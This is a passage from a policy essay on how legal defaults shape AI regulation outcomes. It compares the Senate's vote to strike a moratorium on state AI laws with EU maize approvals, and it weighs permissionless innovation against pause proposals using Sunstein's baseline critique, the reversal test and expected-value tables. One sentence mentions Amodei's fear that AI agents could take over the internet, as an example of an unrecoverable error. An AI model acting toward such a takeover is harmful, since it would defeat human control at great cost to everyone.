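The margin exaggerates the opposition. Tillis was the only senator who did not vote to remove the moratorium, so even Ted Cruz, the Republican behind it, must have voted to remove it. Still, the moratorium was having trouble winning enough support before the vote, according to Axios (2025). Some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI rules, and some worried that the provision put popular internet grants at risk. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed on a weaker version, but Blackburn backed out and offered the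 amendment to strike the moratorium.

The budget bill, like the 2001 tax cuts, was exempt from the filibuster, so the Democratic minority could not block it. But the Senate passed the rest of it by only 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. One more Republican defection would have defeated the bill, so a few Republicans who cared enough about state AI laws had something close to a veto over its contents.

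The default left nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more under consideration, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. It also let states keep passing new ones. California's SB 53 took effect six months after the vote, and New York's RAISE Act also became law later. The states and the supporters of their laws gained both times, while developers that wanted a single national rule lost. Sam Altman had told senators that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

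How much the states gained depends on which version would otherwise have passed. The House version would have given California no choice about its AI law. The Senate version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund. Spread evenly, that is $10 million per state, which California might well have given up to keep its law.

*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes later plans by the moratorium's supporters to add it to the annual defense bill and to act through an executive order. The order the White House issued that December could direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold some funds, but it could not repeal a state law, so a lasting override still needed Congress or the courts.

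R Street, a think tank that favors a federal override, predicted that Congress would struggle to pass AI legislation for the same reasons that had stopped a general privacy law. Members of both parties wanted federal privacy rules but disagreed about liability and how far to override the states. Such a disagreement keeps existing state duties in force and prevents new federal ones, and the deadlock over the two federal drafts of 2026 has again done both.

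### The cases compared

| Case | Who had to agree | Default without agreement | What happened | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting Bt11 and 1507 maize, 2017 | A qualified majority of governments, or else the Commission | No planting until the Commission acted | No majority, and the Commission did not act | Opponents of GM crops |
| Renewing MON810, 2017 | The same | Planting continued | No majority | Monsanto |
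| Importing Bt11 sweet corn, 2004 | The same | The Commission decided | The Commission approved it | Syngenta |
| Wilmington rezoning, 2026 | The city and its voters | The land stayed residential | Voters refused | Residents who opposed the project |
| Maine's statewide pause, 2026 | The legislature and the governor | Construction stayed legal | The governor vetoed the pause | Data center developers |
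| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | Parliament and the Council | Most of the duties started on August 2 | They agreed on a delay | Companies with high-risk systems |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | The House, the Senate and the president | State laws stayed in force | The Senate removed the moratorium | States and supporters of their laws |

Whenever someone refused to agree and no official could make the final decision, the side that preferred the default gained. This is partly true by definition, because a refusal leaves the default in place. The cases are more useful for showing that the default is easy to misidentify. Someone reading the EU's procedure would have expected 1507 to be approved, and someone reading the rules in force in July 2026 would have missed the duties due in August.

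These are also only a few cases, chosen because their defaults were clear and different. They cannot show how often a default decides the result, and few were deadlocks in the strict sense. EU governments were deadlocked over maize, and Maine's governor stopped a bill. But European lawmakers reached a deal, Wilmington's voters refused by a large majority, and nearly every senator voted to drop the moratorium. In such lopsided votes, it is hard to separate the effect of the default from that of what people wanted. The two are easier to separate in the cases of the three maizes and Oregon's school budgets, because the same kinds of voters faced different defaults.

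None of the cases involved a limit on training frontier models, where foreign competition and national security would matter much more than they did in the maize case. Some gains may not last, since the company that wanted to build in Wilmington may find land in another county. A hiring-software company that paid to prepare for August 2026 may have gained nothing from the delay.

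## Does calling something the status quo justify it?

When Maine's governor vetoed the pause on data centers, construction stayed legal, but the veto did not show that it should be legal. Veto player theory can help answer the factual question of what survives a deadlock, but who has to justify a change is a moral and political question. People often confuse the two by assuming that the status quo needs no defense. Both sides of the AI debate do this, each claiming to protect the way things already are.

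### Who is proposing the change?

Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at R Street, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, the idea that experiments with new technologies should generally be legal by default. It "is just about freedom," he says in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on those who propose a technology that may cause harm, as defined by ITIF (2019), a think tank that shares his view. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, he argues that governments should treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty". He writes that people learn from trial and error, and that rules demanding proof in advance interrupt this learning. The loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that never appear.

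From this starting point, a pause is the radical proposal. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. They also proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call this "an unprecedented expansion of government power" in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

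Sanders had used the same adjective for AI itself. "The scale, scope and speed of that change is unprecedented," he said in March, in his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In his view, the companies are changing the world, and a pause would give Congress time to catch up.

Katja Grace makes a more developed case in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She observes that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She suggests trying not to build such machines, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous", which she considers an obvious option that deserves a hearing. *What if we just didn't build AGI* likewise objects to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, as inevitable. It proposes "actively not building"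 AGI until people are far more confident that it is safe. "Actively" is a concession to the other side, because stopping would take effort when several companies are already building AGI.

Holden Karnofsky starts closer to Thierer. In *We're not ready*, he describes his "strong default" that scientific and technological progress is good, but considers AI a big exception because it could transform the world so quickly. Thierer allows exceptions too. For example, he accepts strict precaution where the likely harm is irreversible or catastrophic. He puts autonomous weapons in this group, but not the vast majority of AI. So the two share a presumption but disagree about whether frontier AI is an exception.

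A pause would change the law and stop frontier capabilities from growing, but it would keep the best models about as capable as they are now, so each side is right about some of the pause's effects. The Sanders-Casar bill may not preserve even current capabilities, because its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which the best models of late 2026 arguably do. If they do, the ban would remove existing models as well as prevent new ones.

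### Permission is also a government decision

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy* is the best-known attack on treating existing law as neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. According to the summary in Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the justices' main error was to treat the market under the judge-made common law of property and contract as part of nature, and to use it as the baseline for judging new laws. Critics usually object instead that the justices overruled an elected legislature.

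A baker who agrees to work fourteen hours a day does so under rules about who owns the bakery and which contracts courts will enforce. Governments made those rules and use force to uphold them. A limit on hours therefore replaces one government rule with another, and the older rule needs justification as much as the newer one. By 1937 the Supreme Court had changed its mind and upheld a minimum wage for women, reasoning that a community that supports underpaid workers is in effect subsidizing their employers.

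Bernstein disputed Sunstein's account of the Court. Sunstein conceded in *Reply Lochnering* (2003) that his article "was not a work of legal history", but still argued that the justices had used common-law baselines to question legislation. His argument about neutrality does not depend on who was right, because property and contract are legal rules regardless of what the justices believed.

The freedom to develop frontier AI depends on legal rules, so a government that leaves those rules in place is still involved in AI development. Trade secret law protects a developer's model weights, courts enforce its electricity contracts, and company law shields its shareholders from its debts. Liability law determines whether someone injured by a model can recover anything from the developer.

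Thierer largely accepts that the permissive default is a choice. He wrote for the R Street Institute that policymakers "must make a choice between two general policy defaults", and the institute's *Winning the AI Future* credits America's digital success to "smart policy choices" in the 1990s. He therefore defends the permissive default by its results, which is the kind of defense Sunstein asks for. But those results came from websites and online shops, and they may not carry over to models that can attack computer networks.

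A libertarian could reply that some freedoms are moral rights that people have before any law. This reply is fairly strong for writing and publishing code, which is close to speech, but much weaker for limited liability, which exists only because legislatures created it. Sunstein's argument doesn't show that permission is bad policy. If Congress adopted an approval default, its supporters could not defend it merely by pointing out that it was already in force.

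A more practical reply is that people rely on settled rules when they choose careers or invest in data centers. R Street Institute cites a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. People's reliance on an existing rule is some reason to keep it, whoever made it.

This is a better argument for gradual change than for permanent permission, because advance notice, a transition period or compensation can protect people who relied on the old rule. Much of the $10.3 trillion is also still unspent, and anyone who invests now knows that the heads of leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace. A translator who trained for ten years also relied on a world without capable AI. The law protects the owner of a data center far better than it protects the translator, which Sunstein would call another government choice.

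### The reversal test

Preferring the status quo may also be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One of their examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 percent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and about 58 percent of the others chose to keep their unreliable service. Fewer than 6 percent of either group chose what the other group had.

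Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in whether people should use technology to become more intelligent. Their test works as follows:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a certain quantity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If the answer is yes, the person is claiming that the present value is better than the values on either side of it.
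4. Few values have this property, so the person should explain why the present one does.
5. If the person has no good explanation, status quo bias is a reasonable suspicion.

The reversal test can also start with a proposed decrease. It doesn't show that the present value is wrong, since there may be a good reason to keep it. The disruption of a change may outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States switched to the metric system, or the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed another way to meet the burden of justification, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

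### The level of capability and its rate of growth

The Epoch index, a convenient measure of AI capability, stood at 174 in November 2026. Suppose someone who favors a pause thinks that a level of 184 would make the world worse. They pass the test if they also think that 164 would be better than 174, a drop that would undo less than nine months of progress at the trend of 14 points a year. If they don't, they have to explain why the best level happens to be the one that companies had reached by the end of 2026.

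The advocate can defend the present level, but needs separate reasons against going back and going forward. Going back would disrupt the work of people who already use the present models. Going forward is risky because people have experience with models at 164 and 174, but not at 184. The advocate can add that the best level depends on the available safeguards, so 184 might be acceptable in a few years. Bostrom and Ord also concede that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, so it is a weak objection to someone who accepts slightly better models but opposes superintelligence.

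The result changes if the quantity is the rate of growth. Let the level after *t* years be

*c*(*t*) = 174 + *gt*,

with *g* at 14 points a year. Suppose someone thinks that slowing to 7 points a year would be bad. Would 21 be better? Thierer would presumably welcome faster progress, in which case he passes. But a person who opposes both a slowdown and a government program to speed AI up has to explain what is special about 14.

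One possible explanation is that competition finds the right pace, much as evolution can find the right size for a heart. Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution favors reproduction, which is not the same as well-being. Markets similarly reward profit. Suppose progress at rate *g* is worth 28*g* − *g*² a year to developers and their customers, where *g*² is the rising cost of speed. They will choose a rate of 14. If speed also costs everyone else *g*², through rushed testing and lost jobs, the best rate for society is 7. If everyone else instead gains 14*g* from better medicine, the best rate is 21. The market's rate is best for society only if, at that rate, a little more speed would bring everyone else equal gains and losses.

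So the test gives different results for the level and the rate. For the level, the advocate of a pause has to justify wanting to stay at 174. For the rate, the defender of the present pace has to justify keeping it, while the advocate of a pause wants to cut it to zero. Nobody can preserve both, because growth of 14 points a year raises the level to 188 after one year and 202 after two. If progress is accelerating, even holding the rate at 14 would require a slowdown. The test can expose a weak reason for preferring the present, but a debater who can choose the quantity can also choose which side has to justify its position.

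### When the two meanings come apart

Bostrom and Ord noticed a similar ambiguity. The status quo can be the current value of a quantity or the state that results if nobody intervenes. Their double reversal test uses both. In their example, a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence enough to make up for it. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless somebody poisons the water again. Almost nobody would want to do that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

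An AI version might begin with a fault that disables the best models and lowers the level from 174 to 164. Developers then find a new method that brings it back to 174. When they later repair the fault, the old models and the new method together raise the level to 184. If the world should welcome that last step, there is also a case for going from 174 to 184 when no fault has occurred.

The argument is less persuasive here than in the original because poisoning the water is repugnant, while leaving a model switched off is an ordinary act that companies have already performed. A person who fears untested capability can consistently support the replacement at 174 and still oppose the step to 184. The test also covers only consequences, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Sanders's objection to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that reshape society is about who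 has the right to decide, so it would remain even if 184 turned out to be better for everyone.

### What irreversibility changes

Suppose a new model has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100, and a 10 percent chance of causing permanent damage of 400. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe model to 90. But if tests during that year show for certain whether the model is safe, the developer can abandon a dangerous one, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81.

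Now suppose the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after a loss of only 20.

| If the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait, and tests settle the question | Wait, learn nothing and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent damage of 400 | 50 | 81 | 41 |
| Loss of 20, then withdrawal | 88 | 81 | 79 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the damage is permanent and the tests are informative. The case for a pause therefore needs evidence that researchers would use the time to learn something.

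Thierer doubts that regulators can find most problems in advance, since people discover how a product fails by using it. He quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". Most AI failures, such as a wrong answer or a badly designed product, probably are correctable. But trial and error is a good method only when people can recover from the error, and they might not be able to recover if a group of AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears could happen.

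A pause may also be hard to reverse. If the new agency in the Sanders-Casar proposal never finished its rules, the pause would continue, much as the European Commission's inaction kept two kinds of maize from being grown. A fixed end date would prevent this, but development would then resume even if the rules were not ready. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Both pausing and continuing development could therefore cause permanent harm, and the comparison depends on how likely each harm is.

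### Is inaction a policy choice?

J. B. Branch, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, argues against federal attempts to block state AI laws. While Congress does nothing, Branch writes, "waiting is itself a policy choice". Sunstein's argument supports him, because if existing law is the government's own work, a government that knowingly keeps it is partly responsible for the results.

Responsibility for inaction is harder to assign when many actors hold vetoes. If a senator votes for a licensing bill and the president vetoes it, the president has chosen a permissive law, but the senator has not. If a bill dies because party leaders never schedule a vote, they bear more responsibility than members who would have supported it. Congress as an institution may therefore have chosen to wait even if most of its members did not. To blame a particular person for inaction, a critic should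 show that this person knew of the danger and could have done something useful about it.

Many people also see a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. A legislature that fails to stop a company from training a dangerous model may be less to blame because it only allows the harm. But the distinction can distort judgment. Bostrom and Ord mention omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to lesser harm from acting.

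Waiting can still be right. In the table above, a government that lets a company release a correctable model is making a choice, and it is the right one. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He reasoned that the people should have an impulse first and the government should then respond. This is a serious argument for waiting when public demand is unclear, but it is weaker now that most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

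A guest on a Lawfare podcast asked people who expect to "muddle through" to describe what that would look like and test it as they would any other plan. That seems fair, and the same demand applies to a pause. Its advocates should explain what happens in the second year if developers abroad have continued. They should also count the patients who would have benefited from a medicine the pause delayed, since refusing a technology is as much a choice as permitting it.

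### Should developers have to prove that a model is safe?

The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for a new frontier model. The best reason to place it on developers is that they have the model, the training records and the staff who can test it, whereas an outside critic may have to prove a danger without any of these. Developers also receive the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Liability normally corrects for this by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. A developer that has to produce evidence before it can sell also has a strong incentive to invent better tests.

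Such a rule has precedent. Since 1938, American law has required evidence that a new drug is safe before it can be sold. For many other products, including asbestos and leaded gasoline, governments imposed strict controls only after people had been harmed. Belrose argues that advocates of a moratorium bear the burden of proof because governments don't pause most new technologies. That is what governments have usually done, but the harm caused by asbestos is a reason to doubt that they should.

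The best argument against making developers prove their models are safe is that the proof may be impossible. Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, so a regulator who demands certainty will approve nothing. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them more readily for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. Their standards may also go out of date. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations. According to R Street, Sam Altman told senators in 2025 that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous". OpenAI now writes its own safety cases before major training runs, which suggests that developers can at least argue for safety, though a company that judges its own case bears a much lighter burden than one that has to convince a regulator.

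Thierer's comparison with criminal trials does not settle the matter. Courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. For a new technology, either mistake may be the worse one. If a safe model brings a benefit of *B* and a dangerous one causes a harm of *H*, releasing a model is worthwhile when the probability of danger is below

*B* / (*B* + *H*).

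With a benefit of 100 and a harm of 400, the highest acceptable risk is 20 percent. If the harm is 9,900, it is 1 percent. People will dispute the estimates this calculation needs, but the status quo affects it only to the extent that changing the law has downsides of its own. Who must supply the evidence is also a separate question from how much evidence is enough, so developers could have to supply it even where the law tolerates a fairly high risk.

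The burden of proof can also shift from one side to the other. Critics might first have to show that a class of models could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. Each developer would then have to show that its own model falls below the accepted limit. This would spare most AI products from advance approval. Karnofsky would probably say that critics have already met their burden for the most advanced models, while Thierer could accept this procedure but deny that they have.
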